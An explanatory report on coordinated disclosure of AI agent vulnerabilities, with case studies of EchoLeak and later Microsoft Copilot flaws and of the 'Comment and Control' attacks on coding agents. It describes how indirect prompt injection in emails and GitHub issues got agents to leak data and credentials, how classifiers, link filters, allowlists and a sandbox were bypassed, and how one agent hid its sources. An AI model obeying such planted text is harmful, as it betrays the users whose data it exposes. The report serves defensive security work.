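# Responsible disclosure of AI agent vulnerabilities and the risk of depending on chance discovery

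## How a vulnerability is reported, and what is different about AI agents

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use to do harm, for example to read another person's files. Outsiders such as academics, employees of security firms and hobbyists find many of these weaknesses. The custom is for them to tell the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure, though many still use the older name, responsible disclosure.

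Responsible disclosure developed around ordinary software such as operating systems and browsers, and people who find flaws in AI agents now follow it too. An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads data and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An assistant that summarises an inbox and sends replies is an agent. Agents have some kinds of flaws that older software did not have, because anyone who can get the model to read their text may be able to steer it.

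Coordinated disclosure begins when a well-meaning person finds a flaw. Before that, the vendor has no report to act on and users have no warning. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) reminds vendors that nothing guarantees defenders will find a bug before attackers do. Knowing what happens when someone reports a flaw helps explain what protects users from one that no well-meaning person has reported.

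### One flaw, from discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that can read a user's inbox and send mail. A researcher sends her own test account a message that contains, among ordinary text, an instruction meant for the assistant. When she asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, it forwards a private message from the same inbox to an outside address without her approval.

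She has good reason to stop there. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the fullest recent advice to vendors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The agencies want vendors to let researchers imitate real attackers, but only as far as needed to confirm that a flaw exists. In return, they recommend a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules in good faith.

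On day 0 she reports the flaw through the contact address on the vendor's website. Her report includes a summary, an estimate of the harm and a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. CISA and its partners advise vendors to keep this channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it.

The vendor acknowledges the report on day 2, within the two to three business days that the agencies suggest. If it had not replied, she could have tried again and then gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Security firms include this step in their own policies. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, allows the firm, which tests AI products, to bring in a coordinator after at least three attempts to reach the vendor over 30 days or more.

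Next, an analyst at the vendor repeats the researcher's steps and, if the assistant misbehaves again, rates the flaw's severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 and reflect how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. The email flaw would score high, since the attacker needs only the victim's address. The score partly determines how soon engineers start work. It has no bearing on how soon an attacker will find the flaw, as Silvanovich points out, so Project Zero ignores severity when it sets publication dates.

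On day 40 the vendor changes the assistant so that it cannot send anything without the user's approval. CISA and its partners recommend letting the researcher check such a fix and want developers to search for other cases of the same weakness. Here the vendor would check calendar invitations and shared documents, which also bring strangers' text into the assistant.

The flaw then needs its own public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that users and scanning tools can track it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue these identifiers, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. CERT/CC prefers to let such a vendor assign the identifier, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In cases it coordinates, CERT/CC assigns the identifier itself if no affected vendor is an authority, if a vendor that is an authority declines,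 or if several vendors are involved and nobody is clearly in charge.

The advisory comes with the number. It is the vendor's public notice of the flaw, whom it affects and what to do about it. CISA and its partners say a good advisory should give the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, the remedy, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and the traces an attack would leave. They want it on a web page with no login or paywall. The researcher publishes her own account on the date she agreed with the vendor, which ends the embargo, the period when she kept the details secret.

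In the last phase, deployment, users of ordinary software install the patch. The invented assistant runs on the vendor's own servers, so the change on day 40 reached everybody at once. A vendor in that position may see little point in publishing an advisory. Security specialists call a fix made without one a silent fix. The usual complaint about silent fixes is that users who never hear of a flaw are slow to update, which does not apply when there is nothing to install. Customers still have a reason to want the notice, because without it they do not know to check whether someone read their mail before day 40.

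### Whether to publish at all

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains the reasoning behind each. Supporters of full disclosure publish everything, usually with a working exploit, and some don't tell the vendor first. They argue that publishing lets buyers learn the true state of the product, defend themselves and press the vendor for a fix, and lets other researchers confirm the finding.

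Supporters of no disclosure keep flaws secret from the public, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement, in the hope that attackers will never learn of them. Vendors may also want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. It is hard to judge how well this works because, as CERT/CC observes, these flaws are hidden by definition.

CERT/CC rejects both immediate disclosure and secrecy. It believes that announcing a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting may harm the public. But in its experience, secrecy does not last, because people who find a flaw and see no responsible way to publish it often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

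Much of the disagreement depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If none do, publishing the email flaw on day 0 would give them a method of attack while every customer was still exposed. If attackers are already using it, each day of secrecy keeps customers from switching the assistant off. The finder can rarely tell which is true. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce the risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently.

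A finder can also publish in part, giving users enough to protect themselves but withholding the technical details. Willis (2025) announced a trial of a more limited form of this at Project Zero. Within about a week of each report, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the deadline expires. It would withhold all technical details until the deadline. The trial was mainly meant to help companies that build on other companies' components and may not hear that a fix is coming.

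### Deadlines

Most organisations that regularly report flaws set a disclosure deadline, a date after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. Without one, a vendor could extend the embargo by doing nothing.

CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report. It considers this deadline hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes sooner when attackers are exploiting the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Vendors can also negotiate the publication date.

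Project Zero's 90-day limit is better known, and the policy around it has just changed. From 2021, under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for a 14-day grace period. On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced that the team would drop the extra 30 days and the grace period, because AI tools now help attackers find flaws and work them out from patches. The team now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting or someone else has made public, and for vendors that ask for earlier publication. On rare occasions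 it has also given more time, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

AI companies also have disclosure policies for the flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days after Project Zero's announcement. From 1 January 2027, it will shorten its 90-day deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. It will keep its seven-day limit for flaws under active attack. OpenAI, by contrast, left its timelines open-ended by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). By October 2026 it was asking software maintainers how long the disclosure window should be, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026).

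Firms that specialise in AI security mostly adopt the 90-day deadline. Zenity's *Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows the firm to publish after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever comes first, and rules out reporting channels that require a non-disclosure agreement. Mindgard's policy sets a 90-day deadline in one clause but commits the firm to publishing 30 days after the initial report in another, so a vendor may need to ask which applies.

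The table applies these rules to the invented email flaw, which the vendor fixed on day 40.

| Whose rules apply | Deadline | Details public |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days to patch, then 30 more | Day 70 |
| Project Zero now, as Silvanovich announced | 90 days, patched or not | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from January 2028 | 30 days, patched or not | Day 30, before the fix |
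| Zenity | 90 days or release of a fix | Day 40 at the earliest |
| Mindgard | 90 or 30 days, depending on the clause | Day 90 or day 30 |
| OpenAI | None by default | No fixed date |

The vendor does the same work at the same speed in every row, so the date depends largely on who happened to find the flaw. A researcher working alone can choose any of these limits or set none.

### Instructions hidden in data

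The attack in the invented case is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, web page or other content that it reads as data. It works because the product maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails all reach the model as one sequence. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that once the model is processing the text, it cannot take into account where each piece came from, which he calls the original sin of prompt injection.

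He compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as commands. Programmers can prevent that by sending the database its commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. Training can make it better at ignoring planted instructions, but they still arrive in the same stream as everything else.

An attacker does not need access to the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker only has to plant text in something the agent will read while it works.

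How much harm follows depends on what else the agent can do. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". If the email assistant lacks any one of these, this theft fails. If it cannot read the inbox, it has no private messages to leak. If it reads only mail that the user wrote, a stranger cannot give it instructions. If no data can leave the system without the user's approval, the assistant cannot leak the private message on its own. But an email assistant has all three by design, because people buy it to read private mail, much of it from strangers, and to answer it.

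The trifecta describes data theft, which is only part of the danger. An agent with command-line access could delete files without sending any data out. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that agents act directly on the operating system and connected services, which widens the damage an attack can do.

The same researchers caution that academic papers on attacks against AI are plentiful but documented real incidents are few, and that attackers have preferred cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The studies they cite for that preference date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people had given an agent access to their mail, so the studies are weak evidence about the agents in use today. The low count of incidents is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents.

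### Where agents depart from ordinary software

The same assistant may respond differently to the same malicious email sent twice, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and the rest of the inbox changes from day to day. OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. It accepted attacks of this kind on its agents only if they worked at least half the time. Such a threshold saves the vendor from investigating flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that would still be very useful to an attacker.

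Suppose the hidden instruction works in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent. An analyst who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as mistaken. A fix that does nothing would still pass twenty tests in a row about 12% of the time. But an attacker who sends the email to 10,000 users can expect it to work on about 1,000 of them.

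Fixes are also harder to judge. When a programmer repairs a missing check in ordinary code, the repair usually holds for every input. An email filter for AI agents has to detect malicious instructions that an attacker can phrase in endless ways. In the case Willison describes, Microsoft had such a filter in front of its Copilot assistant, and simple rephrasing got past it. Mindgard has adapted its policy to this problem. It accepts that the remedy for an AI flaw may be a filter or rewritten standing instructions, but it may refuse to call a flaw fixed if a small change of wording brings it back. It will also consider giving extra time to a vendor that has to retrain a model, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime.

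The approval step in the invented case does not have this weakness, because it blocks the outgoing message until the user approves it, regardless of what the incoming email contains. It is less convenient, though, and a user who approves forty messages a day may stop reading them.

An assistant that runs on the vendor's servers can change overnight. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which CERT/CC keeps up to date online, observes that providers of hosted services can often fix a flaw for most customers quickly. But the vendor can just as quickly swap in a new model or connect a new tool, and either might reopen a flaw that an earlier change had closed. Users of a hosted assistant often have no version number to compare with the one in an advisory, as users of installed software do. Testing before release cannot rule out flaws either, because agents assemble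 tools, data sources and other agents while they run. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing.

The person who finds the flaw must also decide whom to tell. One company may have trained the model inside the email assistant, a second built the product around it, and a third switched it on for its staff. The model maker can train the model to resist planted instructions, the product maker decides which tools the assistant has and when it must ask for approval, and the employer decides which mailboxes it may open. Any of the three could have prevented the theft, and each can plausibly say that one of the others should have.

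CERT/CC faced an early form of this problem when it published a notice about a weakness common to all image classifiers and similar systems trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. It could not work out whom to notify, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it. CERT/CC concluded that the usual assumption that a vendor is best placed to fix its own product may not hold for some AI flaws. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a shared system of AI flaw reports, existing disclosure processes still lack precedents for many such cases.

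Ordinary software also has shared flaws, and its maintainers have some practice in handling them. Zorz describes a plan that OpenAI drew up after helping with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Under this plan, maintainers prepare a fix, then give distributors and hosting companies a head start before anything becomes public. That works when the maintainers know who ships their code. An outsider who finds a flaw in a language model may not know which products contain the model, and each additional company they tell makes a leak more likely.

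## EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that took five months to fix

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, a group within the startup Aim Security, found that anyone who could email an office worker could make the worker's Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is an AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. To answer a question, it searches the user's mailbox, stored files and chat history and passes whatever looks relevant to a language model.

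The researchers had no difficulty deciding to report the flaw to Microsoft. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4, but Microsoft had built the product, ran it on its own servers and controlled the protections that failed. It could also fix Copilot without asking customers to install anything. Coordinated disclosure is rarely easier than this, but the fix still took about five months.

### How an unopened email got data out

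EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did, however, have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that touched on many routine office subjects. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email then got past Microsoft's protections one at a time.

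The first was a classifier meant to catch planted instructions. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if to a human colleague and never mentioning AI. Ravia notes that good examples for training such classifiers are scarce.

The second protection removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Without it, Copilot could write a link whose address contained confidential text, and the attacker would receive the text when the user clicked. Microsoft's filter caught links written in the most common notation but missed those written in an equivalent notation, which gave the researchers an attack that needed one click from the user.

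To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers fetch images automatically. This failed at first because a third protection let Copilot's web page load images only from a list of approved sites, which did not include an attacker's server. But the list did include Microsoft's own services, and some would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint that worked only if the user accepted an invitation, then one in Teams that needed no invitation.

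Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the email, so the email also included an instruction not to mention it. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the user would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

The faults in the link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary ones, which a programmer can fix by adding the missing notation to the filter and closing the route through Teams. Stopping Copilot from obeying the email is much harder. In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, compared AI agents to a person who does everything he reads.

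### From January to June

Gruss told Goldman that Aim contacted Microsoft's Security Response Center after discovering the flaw in January. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April, according to the public record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It attempted a fix the same month, then found further security problems around the flaw in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fully repaired the flaw on its servers, also in May. Microsoft published its notice and Aim published its research on 11 June.

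Gruss said five months is "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that reaching the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time. Microsoft's statement to Goldman did not address the delay.

Novelty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and reported to Microsoft. Instructions in an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about five months after its discovery. So by January 2025 Microsoft had already dealt with an attack that used an email to make Copilot act against the user's interests.

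The number of attack routes probably slowed the fix too. Ravia reports that Aim sent Microsoft several versions of the attack. Closing only the Teams route would have left the SharePoint route and the plain link open. A vendor that repairs one route and then looks for others, as CISA and its partners advise, may well find more, which would fit what happened in May.

Aim kept the flaw secret while Microsoft worked on a fix. Under a 90-day deadline, it would have published between 1 April and 1 May, depending on when in January it reported the flaw, and Microsoft would not have finished. Attackers would then have had a description of a working attack, which Ravia believes no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented. Customers could have switched Copilot off, but they had no reason to consider that while the flaw stayed secret, even though an attacker might have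 found it independently.

Goldman reports that Aim said it waited because it hoped other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up". Gruss thought the weakness might extend to Salesforce's Agentforce platform and to agents that use MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting assistants to other applications. Alerting other vendors is a good reason to publish a full account but a weak reason to delay it, since they could not learn from EchoLeak until they heard about it. The stronger reason for waiting is that Copilot's own customers were still exposed. Aim also had a commercial interest in the subject, since by the day of publication it was offering its clients interim protection for other agents.

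### What Microsoft published

Microsoft gave EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both rated the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, with no password and no click. GCVE's copy of the two assessments shows that Microsoft scored it higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, neither of which the database's analysts accepted.

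In its notice, Microsoft described the flaw in one sentence, as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It told customers that they did not need to act and that it had issued the CVE for transparency, according to the copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

CISA and its partners want an advisory to include the root cause and the traces an attack would leave. The CVE record lists only a broad category of weakness, with no traces and no dates for when customers were exposed. A customer who wanted to search old mail for signs of an attack had to rely on Aim's article to know what to look for.

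### The evidence that nobody exploited it

Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Aim said only that it did not know of any affected customers. The notice lists the flaw as not exploited, and on 14 June CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none".

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* and other press reports repeated Microsoft's assurance, but this adds little because the reports all rely on Microsoft or Aim. CISA made its entry three days after the flaw became public, which left little time for an independent investigation.

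Microsoft was well placed to check for attacks because it runs the assistant, hosts the mail and operates the Teams service through which the data would have left. It could have searched for Copilot answers that loaded an image through that service, then traced the emails behind them. The result would be convincing if the logs went back to the day the flaw first became exploitable and the search also covered the other routes. But there is no mention of a search, its period or its method in the statement that Goldman printed. Publishing these details would have let outsiders judge how reliable the assurance was.

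Customers could check far less. The user's browser sent the stolen data to a Microsoft address, and browsers in a company that uses Teams contact such addresses all day. A company could have searched its archived mail for messages like Aim's, but the search would have missed an email that was worded differently.

Some attacks on agents leave customers with even less to examine. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw known as ShadowLeak let an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail inbox. The data left from the service's servers, so the theft could be missing from both the user's browser records and the employer's monitoring software, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

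Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm in the case of EchoLeak. It did keep attackers from learning Aim's method while the method still worked. But only Microsoft has the records to determine whether someone else had used the flaw earlier. Someone would probably have noticed mass theft, but a few careful thefts might have gone unnoticed.

### Later flaws in Copilot

Microsoft seems to have closed the routes that Aim reported, but researchers soon found others. Some were in Copilot Personal, a separate product for consumers. (GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is different again.)

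The data security firm Varonis found two flaws in Copilot Personal. In both, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot carried out instructions contained in the address. Varonis describes the first flaw in *Reprompt* (2026). One of Copilot's safeguards applied only to its first web request, so the researchers got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber.

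The second flaw, CoSnitch, could also expose data from other services the user had connected to Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. In its notice, Microsoft credited three separate finders, one of them an employee, and told users they did not need to do anything.

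That advice may have been wrong for anyone attacked before August. According to a United Nations University account, an attacker could plant instructions in Copilot's memory of a user, and these would survive a password change until the user found and cleared them by hand.

Four of the Copilot flaws have public dates for both the start of the process and the fix:

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
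|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email flaw in *Trust No AI* | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 (discovered) | July 2024 | About 5 months |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months, or 5 by Aim's account |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

Microsoft would have missed a 90-day deadline in all four cases. If unfamiliarity had been the main cause of the delay in 2025, later fixes should have been faster, yet CoSnitch took the longest. Four cases in two products are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of improvement.

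Other flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot have almost no public history. Microsoft published CVE-2026-24299 on 19 March 2026 with a score of 5.3, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). The entry has no finder, report date or fix date. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own separate scale and listed it as not exploited, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). The description is a single sentence about command injection, which Microsoft reused word for word for a flaw in May, listed in GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), and for another in June. An outsider cannot tell from that sentence whether the attack came by email or whether an earlier fix had failed.

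Two more notices, from October 2025 (STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025) and January 2026 (CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307*, 2026), matched EchoLeak's score of 9.3. The run of notices does not prove that Copilot became less safe, because more researchers may have been looking and Microsoft was announcing flaws that it could have fixed silently.

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw that is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because Microsoft gave the two notices the same title and published them almost exactly a year apart. Microsoft announced SearchLeak on 4 June 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Its score is 6.5, lower than EchoLeak's, partly because the victim has to click a link.

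However, the data left in a familiar way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the browser loaded an image while Copilot was still writing its answer, before a filter could make the image harmless. The image request went to Bing, an approved site, and Bing fetched the attacker's address, as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the approved list that Ravia printed in June 2025, so checking that list for services that fetch outside addresses might have caught the problem a year earlier. This part of the repair did not depend on any advance in AI, and Varonis notes that programmers have known about this type of bug for more than a decade.

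Aim's researchers, who now work at the security company Cato Networks, also returned to Copilot. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three new zero-click attacks. Like EchoLeak, each begins with an unread email that takes effect when the user asks Copilot for something. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again ran through Bing. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no exploitation.

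Cato's team concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this. But its three attacks support the claim, because they show that a stranger could still give Copilot instructions by email more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

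## Comment and Control: three vendors paid for reports and issued no advisory

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researchers who reported a set of flaws in the companies' coding agents but issued no CVE or advisory, even though users of two of the three agents have to update the software themselves. Microsoft, by contrast, published a CVE when it fixed EchoLeak, although customers had nothing to install.

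Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first flaw, in Anthropic's agent. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to show that the same approach worked on agents from Google and GitHub. He published the findings on 15 April 2026. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) explains that the name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the security term for the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over.

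### How a bug report can expose a key

GitHub is a website where programmers store and develop code. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub can run automated tasks, called workflows, when either arrives. Many projects now use a workflow to start an AI agent that sorts new issues or reviews pull requests. The workflow holds credentials for the agent, typically a key to a paid language model and a token that gives access to the project.

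In Guan's attack, a stranger files an issue or pull request that contains instructions. The agent reads the text as part of its task, runs commands that reveal the credentials, and posts the credentials where the stranger can see them. The attacker needs no server because the instructions and credentials both travel through GitHub.

EchoLeak worked only if the victim asked Copilot a suitable question. Workflows could start the Anthropic and Google agents automatically, so nobody on the victim's side had to do anything. GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues, started only when someone assigned it one. But the researchers put their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the person assigning the issue saw an ordinary request.

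Guan traces all three flaws to the same design weakness. Each vendor let its agent process strangers' text in an environment that also held powerful tools and credentials. This is another instance of Willison's "lethal trifecta", with a public comment as the channel for leaking data. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, is the plainest example. Its code inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's instructions, set no limit on the agent's tools, and passed on every credential in the workflow's environment, although an agent that reads code and comments on it needs very little of this access.

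GitHub had taken more care. It filtered credentials out of the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's work for credentials before publishing it, and restricted which sites the agent could contact. The researchers got past all three because the filter did not cover other programs on the same machine, the scanner recognised credentials only in their usual form, and the list of permitted sites had to include GitHub itself. As with EchoLeak, the outer defences failed for reasons that had little to do with AI.

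Other vendors' agents have the same weakness. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, built a framework that runs attacks on live GitHub workflows in temporary projects, and used it to evaluate eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four AI providers. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 such workflows and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws in 440 projects. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI components for workflows they examined, only 21 had an explicit control over who could start them.

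### What the vendors did with the reports

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens. After confirming that it could, the company raised the report's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan $100 in November. It also blocked the command he had used and added a security passage to its documentation.

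Guan points out that another command achieves the same result. He clarified in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that the attack still works in principle with a different payload, though he had not tried to fully bypass the fix.

Google paid $1,337, a figure Guan gives in his own account and SecurityWeek repeats, although The Next Web calls the amount undisclosed. Google resolved the issue between October and November 2025, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. To do so, it added protective wording to the agent's standing instructions. The agent kept the same tools, so a stranger who got past the new wording could do as much damage as before.

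GitHub received its report in February 2026 and closed it, calling the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then examined the product's code and showed GitHub the filter that was meant to keep credentials from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March. When it resolved the report, it called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

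| Vendor and agent | Reported | Severity | Bounty | Remedy | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | 9.4, critical | $100 | Blocked one command | Passage in the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | By November 2025 | No score in Guan's account | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions | No advisory |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | February 2026 | No score; at first "not a significant security risk" | $500 | No specific fix announced | No advisory |

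The vendors had reasons for treating these reports differently from ordinary bugs. Anthropic said its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is reasonable for a company that runs the reviewer only on its own staff's changes, but it makes less sense for a public project, where the pull requests that most need a security review come from strangers. Anthropic's $100 bounty fits its stated position better than the 9.4 severity score it gave the report.

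GitHub's position also has some merit. If the agent's commands can inspect other programs on the same machine, a proper fix may mean rebuilding the environment, which takes longer than correcting a line of code. But users need to hear about a known limitation at least as much as a newly discovered one. GitHub had built a filter to prevent this exposure, so its users had some reason to think they were safe.

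The Next Web suggests a more general explanation, that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents. Even so, after Wang and colleagues reported flaws of the same kind, two much smaller projects fixed their workflows and the flaws received CVEs. The projects were nnUNet, which is used for medical imaging, and XTuner, a toolkit for training language models. Seven more of the reported cases had CVEs pending, including one in a project with four stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

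### Who stays exposed without an advisory

A workflow specifies which version of a component to run. Some projects always run the newest version, while others pin one and keep it until somebody edits the workflow. Security guides often recommend pinning because it prevents an attacker who takes over a component from getting altered code into every project that uses it. So projects that followed this advice were the most likely to keep running the old version of Anthropic's or Google's agent.

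A scanning tool would normally warn these users, but The Next Web notes that without a CVE or an advisory, the tool reports nothing and security teams have nothing to track. Guan worries that the users may never learn that they are vulnerable or under attack.

Nobody has published a count of the affected projects, and not every project that runs these agents is at risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the code. Guan says some projects override this setting. The default also does not cover issues, which the researchers used against Google's agent.

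Updating would not have been enough for a project that had already been attacked, because a stolen model key usually works until its owner replaces it. In an advisory, a vendor could have told maintainers to replace their keys and search their old workflow logs, where credentials taken through Anthropic's reviewer could appear without any trace in the pull request's comments. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own service, so its users had no version to update, but they could still have checked past issues for hidden text, as Guan advised.

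An advisory usually tells users to install a particular version. Anthropic and Google would have had some trouble writing that kind of advisory because their newest versions were only partly fixed. An advisory could still have told users to keep secrets out of workflows that strangers can trigger, which would have protected people on every version.

### Later flaws that did receive CVEs

Guan soon had another complaint about Anthropic. Claude Code, the company's general coding agent, has a sandbox that limits which sites it can contact, and on 3 April 2026 Guan reported a way around the limit. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic replied that its own team had already found the flaw and shipped a fix on 31 March. Guan objected that Anthropic had assigned no CVE and left the fix out of the release notes. Although Anthropic had found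 the flaw first, users still had no notice that the sandbox had been faulty since October 2025.

In an earlier fault in the same sandbox, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. That fault did get a CVE, but Anthropic assigned the CVE to an underlying software library that, as Guan observed, many Claude Code users did not know they were running.

By the end of June 2026, both Anthropic and Google had published CVEs for related flaws in their coding agents. Google's, CVE-2026-12537, affected the Gemini CLI tool and the GitHub component built on it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that when the tool ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. A stranger who supplied a malicious settings file could therefore run commands on the machine before the sandbox started. Google changed how the tool decides which folders to trust and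 warned that this might break existing workflows.

Google's advisory covered a different flaw from the one Guan's team had reported, and it listed the affected versions. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April, nine days after Guan's article. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) dates the CVE to 24 June, so tools that track only CVE numbers missed the flaw for two months. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits two outside reporters, Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham.

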